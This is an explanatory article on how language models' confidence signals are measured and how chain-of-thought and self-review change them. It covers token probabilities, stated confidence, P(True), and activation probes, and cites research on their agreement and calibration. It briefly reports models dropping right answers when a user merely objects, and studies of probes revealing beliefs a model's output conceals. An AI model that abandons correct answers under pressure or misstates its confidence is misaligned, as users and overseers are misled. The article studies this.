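# How chain-of-thought prompting and self-review change a language model's accuracy and confidence signals

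## What counts as a language model's confidence, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. The model's confidence is any number used to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. That number can come from these probabilities, the model's own wording, its behaviour over repeated attempts, or its internal state. Engineers use such numbers to decide which answers to accept, which to pass to a person, and when the model should decline to answer.

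Two common techniques for improving a model's answers also affect these confidence scores. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Self-review asks a model to check its own answer and then keep or change it, without outside feedback. Both add text before the final answer, which can change the answer, the model's confidence in it, or both.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

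Models read and write tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a running sum: every layer of the network reads the vector, computes an update and adds it. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden activations. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives that step in one line:

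$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Here $h_L$ is the last layer's activation at the current position, LN is a normalising step, and the matrix $W_U$ gives each vocabulary token a raw score, called a logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that sum to 1. The model can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random from this distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often random draws pick less probable tokens. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

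The probability a model assigns to "105" depends on the preceding text, $x_{\le t}$. The model assigns one probability after a bare question, another after a paragraph of working, and another after a request to check an earlier answer.

### Three ways of answering

One example question is "A train leaves at 14:20 and arrives at 16:05. How many minutes does the trip take?" The three conditions differ in what the prompt adds to it.

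- Direct answering: "Reply with the number only."
- Chain-of-thought prompting: "Work through the problem step by step, then write the number after 'Answer:'."
- Self-review, with the question and the model's first answer in view: "Check this answer. Keep it if it is right and correct it if it is wrong."

The first two are harder to distinguish in a reasoning model, because its developers have trained it to write long reasoning before answering, whether or not it is prompted to.

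Researchers word the review step differently, and the wording is part of what they test. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used an open invitation to revise: "Review your solution carefully. If you find any errors, correct them." Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked again with an instruction that favours keeping the answer: "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had the model criticise its earlier reasoning and give a new confidence, but did not let it change the answer, so accuracy could not change.

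Pushback from a user differs from a re-ask, even when it carries no information about the right answer. In Tran's test of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, the re-ask turned 5 right answers wrong, while the remark "I think that's wrong" alone turned 71 wrong. In a study, the phrase "asking the model to reconsider" could refer to either.

### Confidence in the output

*Answer-token probability and entropy.* When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve directly as a confidence score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, took the logits of the option letters only, applied softmax to those, and used the share of the chosen letter. Answer-token entropy describes the whole spread instead. For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, Shannon entropy is

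$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Four equally likely options give 1.39 nats. If one option has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy falls to 0.17. Low entropy means that one token dominates, and it carries no information about whether that token is the right one. (What the spread measures once a page of reasoning already points to the answer is a separate problem.)

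Longer answers need some way of combining tokens. A common choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$c = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i\mid x, a_{<i})\Big)^{1/n}$$

so that long answers do not lose out merely by having more factors. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, where the plain product would be 0.36. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction; the others need elicitation or interpretation. "Token entropy" has a looser use too: *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) averages entropy over up to 20 generated tokens, which mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about phrasing.

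The token scores a model gives an answer depend heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. Across five open models and four question sets, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Changing the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by score, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones far better with the original prompt. A token probability published without its prompt is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

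*Sampled-answer entropy and sample agreement.* Confidence can also be measured by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and checking how much the final answers vary. Sample agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Sampled-answer entropy applies the Shannon formula to the shares of all the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) draws five continuations at temperature 0.7, extracts a final answer from each and computes entropy in nats. If the five answers split three to two, agreement is 0.6 and entropy is 0.67. If they split three, one and one, agreement is still 0.6, but entropy rises to 0.95 because the two minority answers differ from each other.

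Definitions of confidence based on repeated sampling vary, and the differences matter when there are few samples. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) scores any chosen answer by the fraction of samples that match it, and gives 20 as an example sample size. The medical study of probe robustness draws only three samples and compares them with the greedy answer, so only four scores are possible. When answers are free-form, researchers must also decide which ones count as the same. Semantic entropy groups answers with equivalent meaning before measuring the spread; Zhang and colleagues used a separate language model to do the grouping.

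*Stated confidence and P(True).* The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Kim and Kang's prompt asks for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, while other prompts offer a scale of 1 to 5 or a list of verbal labels. Stated confidence may be the only signal available from closed commercial models, which Mei and colleagues note generally don't expose their logits. This is also why so much of the research comparing several signals uses open models of modest size.

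The confidence a model expresses depends heavily on the format of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that punished errors. The formats ranked the same questions differently, with rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This suggests that they don't all measure one stable quantity. Of 15,000 integer replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, yet in about a quarter of those cases the model passed when allowed to. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports similar clustering elsewhere, with more than 75% of replies on a 0–100 scale falling on three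 values.

P(True) sits between asking and measuring. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)" from the next-token distribution. Many later studies normalise over the two options:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}$$

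P(True) is continuous, so it avoids the bunching seen in the confidence numbers a model states, but it is not automatically well scaled. When Kadavath and colleagues gave their models no worked examples, P(True) was around 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved the scaling. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, which, unlike P(True), does not depend on a particular proposed answer.

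Reading a model's probabilities directly and asking the model about them are different measurements. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two on tasks such as predicting the last word of a sentence. Questions like "what word is most likely to come next?" gave results that differed from the model's own next-word probabilities, and usually did no better on the task. The study tested older models' knowledge of language, but research on confidence makes the same distinction.

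### Confidence inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden activations. In the simplest form it multiplies an activation vector $h$ by learned weights and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position for each, labels the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$. The researcher then has to test the probe on questions that weren't used to fit it. Tran's probe for correctness appeared perfect on its training questions, but on held-out questions it ranked right answers above wrong ones only about 85% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether even a successful probe has found something that should be called a belief. Here, "belief" means a readable signal.

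What a probe measures depends on the labels it is trained to predict. Studies have used two kinds of label, and the two bodies of work are easy to confuse.

An answer-belief probe predicts which answer the model will give. For the train question, it might output 0.9 for "105" and 0.1 for "95" while the model is still writing. A correctness-belief probe outputs one number, the chance that the model's answer is right, whatever that answer is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trains correctness probes both early in the reasoning and at the line with the final answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reads activations during mathematical reasoning to predict whether the model will succeed. A model can be fully settled on an answer while its correctness belief is low, as when a student writes down the only answer they can think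 of but suspects it is wrong. The reverse is odder but possible, since a model could be undecided between two phrasings of a question it will get right either way.

The distinction matters in self-review because a strong answer belief after review predicts that the model will keep its answer, but doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the answer is true.

Each kind of probe can also detect something other than what its label suggests. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, built puzzles with several candidate answers and let a model reason through them. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, a probe identified that answer about 18% of the time, which is no better than chance. One token before, it succeeded 86% of the time. The increase could mean that the model was reaching a decision, or only that it was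 about to write that word. So they also looked at moments just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate in passing. At those moments, a probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer succeeded 22% of the time. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate. The results are therefore a reason to check whether an answer probe is detecting only the next word, but they don't show that this is always the case.

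Correctness probes can become unreliable when a model is asked a question again. Tran fitted a probe on first answers, froze it, and applied it after the re-ask. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on held-out questions that the model answered wrongly both times, which should not happen if the probe measures correctness. The probe seemed to track whether the model kept its answer. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern, but on four other models the pattern failed the held-out test. Some probes are trained to predict something other than correctness, such as the one in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, which predicts whether repeated samples will disagree.

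### Scoring a signal: ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. For each answer, we record the answer-token probability and the model's stated confidence. The model then reviews every answer, and we record both measures again. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Question | First answer | Token probability | Stated confidence | Reviewed answer | Token probability, reviewed | Stated confidence, reviewed |
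|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.55 | right | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.65 | right | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.55 | right | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.65 | right | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.65 | right | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 7 | right | 0.93 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.96 |
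| 9 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Start with the first answers. Accuracy is 6/10, or 0.6.

Calibration asks whether confidence equals the actual rate of correct answers: among answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

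$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Measured by ECE with ten bins of equal width, the stated confidences are much better calibrated than the token probabilities. The token probabilities all fall between 0.9 and 1. Their mean is 0.947 and the accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.347, which is very high. Five of the stated confidences are 0.55 and the other five are 0.65. Three answers in each group are right, so each group's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.05, and ECE is 0.05.

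Discrimination is about order. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

The six right answers in $R$ and four wrong answers in $W$ form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Token probability is higher for the right answer in every pair except question 7 (right, 0.93) and question 6 (wrong, 0.94), so its AUROC is 23/24, or 0.958. Stated confidence is higher for the right answer in 6 pairs, lower in 6 and tied in 12. Its AUROC is therefore (6 + 12/2)/24, or 0.5, the level expected by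 chance.

Token probability is therefore the more useful signal here, despite its poor calibration. Keeping only answers with a token probability of at least 0.95 leaves five, all correct. Keeping only those with a stated confidence of 0.65 also leaves five, but two are wrong, the same error rate as in the full set. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. If we map the top five token probabilities to values near 1 and the bottom five to values near 0.2, without changing their order, ECE falls almost to zero and AUROC stays at 0.958. No rescaling that preserves order can make the stated scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) relies on this property when it compares stated confidence (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60) with recalibrated token confidence (0.63 to 0.75) and treats the gap in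 ranking as the real difference between them.

The Brier score is an attempt at a single verdict. With $y_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared error of the confidence:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Token probability scores 0.341 and stated confidence 0.243, so stated confidence gets the better score here even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score equals reliability (a penalty for miscalibration) minus resolution (a credit for this separation) plus uncertainty (a constant that depends only on accuracy). For stated confidence, that is 0.0025 − 0 + 0.24. Its resolution is zero, but its reliability penalty is small because it stays close to the average accuracy.

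One confidence signal can be better calibrated than another but worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions after adjusting the raw scores for calibration. Stated confidence had roughly half the expected calibration error of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but also half the resolution, because it clustered near the overall rate of correct answers. Two signals can also rank answers about equally well but differ in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's stated probability have AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the stated probability has twice the probe's calibration error.

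Both metrics have weaknesses. ECE depends on how answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin instead of using bins of equal width. Doing the same with two bins of five raises the ECE of our token probabilities from 0.347 to 0.377, because slight underconfidence in the top half no longer offsets the overconfidence below. AUROC doesn't depend on binning or scale, but Liu and colleagues caution that it mixes a model's skill at the task with its skill at judging itself. This complicates comparisons before and after reasoning. If reasoning fixes the easy mistakes, the later AUROC is computed on a harder set of errors and can drop even though the confidence signal is no worse.

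### When two signals agree

Signal match is how closely two confidence signals agree on the same answers, either in how they rank them or in how much confidence they assign. It can be measured without knowing which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues use correlation to measure agreement in ranking and distance to measure agreement in level, and they treat both as separate from calibration. In our first round, the signals matched poorly on both measures. Token probability averaged 0.35 higher than stated confidence, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

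Review appears to put this right. In the reviewed columns every stated confidence sits exactly 0.02 below the token probability, so the two signals rank the questions identically and almost coincide in level. An engineer who checked one against the other would be reassured. Meanwhile question 7 has gone from right to wrong, and both signals have become nearly worthless:

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
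|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, first answer | 0.6 | 0.347 | 0.341 | 0.958 |
| Stated confidence, first answer | 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.243 | 0.500 |
| Token probability, reviewed | 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.360 |
| Stated confidence, reviewed | 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.360 |

An AUROC of 0.36 is worse than chance, because wrong answers now tend to receive slightly more confidence than right ones. The reviewed scores also show saturation, meaning that nearly all answers, right and wrong, receive confidence close to the maximum. Saturated scores are always poorly calibrated when accuracy is well below 1. Saturation need not destroy ranking, since the first-round token probabilities were all above 0.9 and still sorted the answers almost perfectly. But the ranking then depends on differences in the second or third decimal place, which rounding can erase and a stated confidence of "95%" would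 not show.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are mostly only weakly correlated. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between the two on individual questions. They attribute part of this to saturation, because models trained to follow instructions often have both signals clustered near the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate. Clustered signals can be close in value even when they are weakly correlated, so a small gap between them is weak evidence that they track each other.

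The signals can also disagree within one conversation. After Tran's re-ask, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, its length-normalised token probability rose by 0.14, the probe score rose by 0.15, and P(True) changed by no more than 0.01. Accuracy fell by about two points. A researcher who recorded only one of the four signals could have concluded that re-asking lowers, raises or barely changes the model's confidence, depending on the signal. The signals also disagreed in other models, though not in exactly the same pattern.

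## Does a model hold a belief about its answer that its output does not show?

On some tasks, a classifier trained on a model's activations can separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's token probabilities or its own true-or-false verdict can. It is much less clear that the classifier detects a belief about correctness. Activations carry information about question difficulty, topic and the model's own opinion of its answer, and most tests don't distinguish between these signals.

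### How to build a correctness probe

A correctness probe is an ordinary supervised classifier, and most of the effort goes into labeling and testing. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) describes a complete procedure. Wang asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to compute figures from company filings, such as a change, a ratio or a share of a total.

1. *Collect answers.* Each model answered about 6,100 questions from a benchmark called FinQA and 1,138 from another, TAT-QA. Greedy decoding gave one answer per question. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, so these are chain-of-thought answers, not direct ones.
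2. *Label them.* A program compared each final number with the reference answer, allowing a 2% error and some changes of unit. By the study's own estimate, 4–6% of the labels are still wrong.
3. *Save activations.* Wang ran each model once more over its prompt and answer, took the activation at two-thirds of the network's depth for every generated token, and averaged them. Many studies read a single token instead, usually the last one of the answer or the one after it.
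4. *Fit the classifier.* Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels, with a penalty on large weights.
5. *Test on held-out data.* The study split the questions into five parts and scored each part with a probe fitted on the other four. All questions about one filing stayed in one part. A random split puts questions about the same filing on both sides, which inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

When the labels were shuffled, the probe's score fell to about 0.5, as expected. But the same kind of probe still reached 0.625 when trained on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B. The wording of a question alone partly predicts whether the model will answer it correctly, so the baseline for a probe on this task is about 0.63, not 0.5.

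Over all answers, the real probes scored 0.73–0.79, P(True) 0.66–0.73, and the best score based on token probabilities 0.59–0.71. Wang also sampled eight more answers to each question and separately examined the cases in which all eight matched the original. On FinQA, these unanimous answers looked the safest, but 15–23% of them were wrong. The probes had a larger advantage among the unanimous answers, scoring 0.70–0.77 while the best single output signal scored 0.55–0.62. TAT-QA had only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers per model, too few to establish an advantage there.

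The difference is big enough to be useful. Reviewers who can check 20% of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers would find 45% of the errors if they ranked the answers by probe score, and 37% if they ranked them by P(True). So these models' activations carry information about errors that the low-compute output signals lack.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

Researchers knew by 2023 that probes could beat a model's own answers, and some described the mismatch as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked that description on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared querying, which reads the probability a model gives to each candidate answer, with probing, which classifies the activations for a question and candidate answer as correct or incorrect. They sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

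- Confabulation: the query is confident and wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- "Deception": the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because they make no claim about intent.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some inputs and the query on others.

For GPT-J, probing raised accuracy from 61.8% to 62.5% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), from 84.1% to 88.6% on SciQ (science exam questions) and from 50.4% to 71.0% on CREAK (true and false factual claims). "Deception" was frequent only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements arose because the probe or the query was uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. A weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the query also provided information that the probe lacked.

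The comparison somewhat favored the probe, which had learned from many labelled examples while the query had none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, its direct answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The query's 50.4% accuracy on CREAK, a true-or-false task, is about chance, so the one prompt they used there may have failed to draw out what the model had learned. The proportions of each type of disagreement are weak evidence about current models, but sorting disagreements by type is still useful because a probe that beats the output may only be better at estimating uncertainty.

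### Stated confidence as a lossy report

A model's outputs are also inconsistent with one another. In the 30-model comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option averaged 0.135 across individual questions. The correlation rises to 0.48 when each combination of task, model and prompt is averaged into a single point, because averaging hides the inconsistency.

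That higher figure mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, tend to score higher on both measures than base models, which have not had that training. The correlation between averages is only 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence, against 0.191 for base models.

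The wording of the prompt changed stated confidence more than it changed the option probabilities. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with option probability. An instruction to reflect the final-layer probabilities brought no significant improvement. Removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on the option probabilities.

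Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because replies cluster and many different internal values produce the same number. When replies were more spread out, the correlation was higher, but so was the average distance between the two scores, so spread alone doesn't make the numbers accurate. Stated confidence still carries some useful information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, a plain majority vote over 16 samples was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence was right 78.3% of the time. Only the prompt for the weighted vote asked for confidence, so the weighting may not explain the whole improvement.

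### Readiness to commit

If stated confidence only loosely follows the option probabilities, it may be following something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested one candidate, the model's readiness to stand behind its answer. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100.
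3. In another call, it sees the question and answer again and chooses whether to commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

Nothing in the first two steps mentions the third. For comparison, the study took the model's probability for its chosen option and rescaled it on separate questions to improve its calibration. Each confidence signal then has two AUROCs on the same answers. One measures how well it separates right from wrong, the other how well it separates answers the model commits to from answers it withholds. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

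$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A signal that predicts abstention only because it tracks correctness should have a gap near zero. Kumaran measured the gap in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, all answering without reasoning, on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Range of the gap | Median gap |
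|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence number | 0.51–0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated answer probability | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the confidence number leaves out one combination, in which Gemma 4 replied "100" more than 98% of the time. The standard prompt for the third step included the warning "It's better to be safe than sorry", which could have produced an unusual kind of abstention. Without that wording, GPT-4o's abstention rate on one benchmark fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern of gaps remained. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, where the gap for confidence labels was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

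A positive gap alone proves little, because it can arise mechanically. If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below a threshold, stated confidence would predict abstention almost perfectly but correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To address this, Kumaran used a linear regression to subtract the part of stated confidence that the calibrated answer probability could predict. For the confidence labels, the remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (median 0.49). After the reverse subtraction, the remainder of the answer probability still predicted correctness, at 0.69.

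So stated confidence and the later decision share something that has little to do with whether the answer is right. It could be a disposition to commit, but it could also be a misjudgement of the answer. A model that misjudges a wrong answer as reliable will state high confidence and then commit, because both prompts show the same question and answer. The subtraction would not remove this error. Kumaran partly allows for this, and says that stated confidence is still confidence, but organised more around behaviour than around truth.

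The activations showed a similar pattern. The study ran Gemma 4 over the questions and its own answers and saved the activation at the token just after each answer, before the model had seen the prompt about committing. Activity at this position also helps predict which errors a model will detect. A probe trained to predict the model's later decision about committing reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the same two probes scored 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the decision signal appeared after that point.

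The linear probe's 0.66 for correctness is about what a classifier gets by combining the two stated confidences with the calibrated answer probability. On this task, the probe therefore found almost nothing about correctness that the outputs didn't already show. The decision probe beat its equivalent combination by about 0.12, so the information missing from the outputs was mainly about what the model would do next.

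Kumaran also intervened on Gemma 4's activations. The study calculated a direction from the difference between average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then removed the part shared with answer probability. Pushing activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time to begin with.

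### Question difficulty and topic

A probe might score well just by recognising questions the model tends to get wrong, without evaluating any particular answer. In Wang's data, a probe that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored 0.70–0.73 on the unanimous FinQA answers. Reading the answer as well added about 0.04 for two of the models and nothing measurable for Llama. Most of the probe's advantage on those answers was therefore available before the model answered.

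Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues studied this early signal, which they call a solvability belief, in *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025). They began with 3,000 problems that a model had either solved or failed, removed those whose format could give away the outcome, and matched the rest for topic and prompt length, which left 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted the outcome with 74.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and more flexible classifiers did no better. Topic and length therefore can't account for the whole signal, but difficulty still can, since a solvability belief would be more or less an estimate of difficulty.

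Sanyal and colleagues then tried to change the belief by adding the probe's weight vector to the activation at the last prompt token before the model solved the problem. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's predicted chance of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. Logic puzzles, coding and planning gave the same result. They conclude that the belief does not influence how the model solves the problem, and that the model uses separate systems to assess a problem and to solve it.

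The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ to $h$ raises $w^{\top}h$ whatever the rest of the network does, so the probe's output was certain to jump. The unchanged accuracy could mean that the model doesn't use its solvability belief while solving, or that it never used the probe's direction. It would also be strange if making a model more confident made it better at solving problems. Such a signal would be more useful for deciding whether to answer, and Kumaran's intervention did change that decision.

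Topic can enter in a less obvious way, when a model learns its own track record. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten models, each with a probe attached, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, with no chain of thought. The correlation with true accuracy on held-out categories was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. What the trained score tracked depended on how closely a question resembled the training data:

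| Qwen3.5-9B, tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, close to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Output consistency here means how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option, so it is high when answer-token entropy is low. Consistency and accuracy differ on questions that a model reliably gets wrong, where consistency is high and accuracy is close to zero. Many such questions on unfamiliar medical topics received high scores. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

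Wang's probes had a similar weakness. When they were trained on one financial benchmark and tested on the other, their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than the plain output signals. A probe that scores well on familiar questions may therefore have learned where the model tends to fail, which is useful but isn't the same as detecting a general signal that the model is wrong.

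### The model's own judgement

A probe may also be detecting whether the model would call its answer correct. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because the model's judgement usually matches the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where they differ.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu randomly chose one right and one wrong answer and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only the pairs in which both verdicts were clear, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model received this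 question.

Every answer is then right or wrong ($R$ or $W$), and the model says yes or no to it ($Y$ or $N$). With $\mu$ for the average activation of each group, two directions separate the influences:

$$w_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{RN})+(\mu_{WY}-\mu_{WN})\big]$$

$$w_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{RY}-\mu_{WY})+(\mu_{RN}-\mu_{WN})\big]$$

Comparing right answers that the model rejects ($RN$) with wrong answers that it endorses ($WY$) can show whether a signal tracks truth or the model's verdict. A signal for truth should score $RN$ higher, and a signal for the verdict should score $WY$ higher.

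Lu first tried a plain correctness direction, the average activation of right answers minus that of wrong ones. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, it scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests, with AUCs (the same measure as AUROC) from 0.57 to 0.87. The direction therefore followed the model's verdicts, even though they were not used to compute it.

Splitting the signal into a judgement direction and a correctness direction did not produce a measure of truth that works across subjects. Across subjects, the judgement direction predicted the verdict with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93, but the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUCs of only 0.17 to 0.44. An AUC of 0.3 here means that an endorsed wrong answer scored higher than a rejected right one in 70% of pairs. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Even within a single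 subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight tests.

This seems to conflict with Wang's results, where probes beat P(True), which also measures the model's verdict. On FinQA, the probes' scores still correlated with correctness, at 0.23 to 0.38, after a linear adjustment for every output measure of confidence. The studies' designs could explain the difference. Wang compared answers to different questions, so a probe could do better by detecting which questions were hard. Lu compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, which removes most of that advantage. Much of the information a probe adds to the model's verdict may therefore be about the question. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

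Lu's conflict cases come from a selected set of questions with clear verdicts, so they don't show how often a correctness probe would mislead in ordinary use. Differences between averages are also crude probes, and a classifier fitted to one task, or a non-linear one, might find a truth signal that they miss.

### Which controls answer which objection

Each rival explanation calls for its own control, and a high AUROC on held-out questions rules out none of those below.

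| What the probe might read | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Train the same probe on the network's input layer | Wang: AUROC of 0.62–0.67, well above 0.5 |
| Topic and prompt length | Match solved and unsolved problems on both | Sanyal and colleagues: a signal remains |
| Difficulty of the question | Fit on differences between right and wrong answers to one question | Lu: the judgement direction still transfers better |
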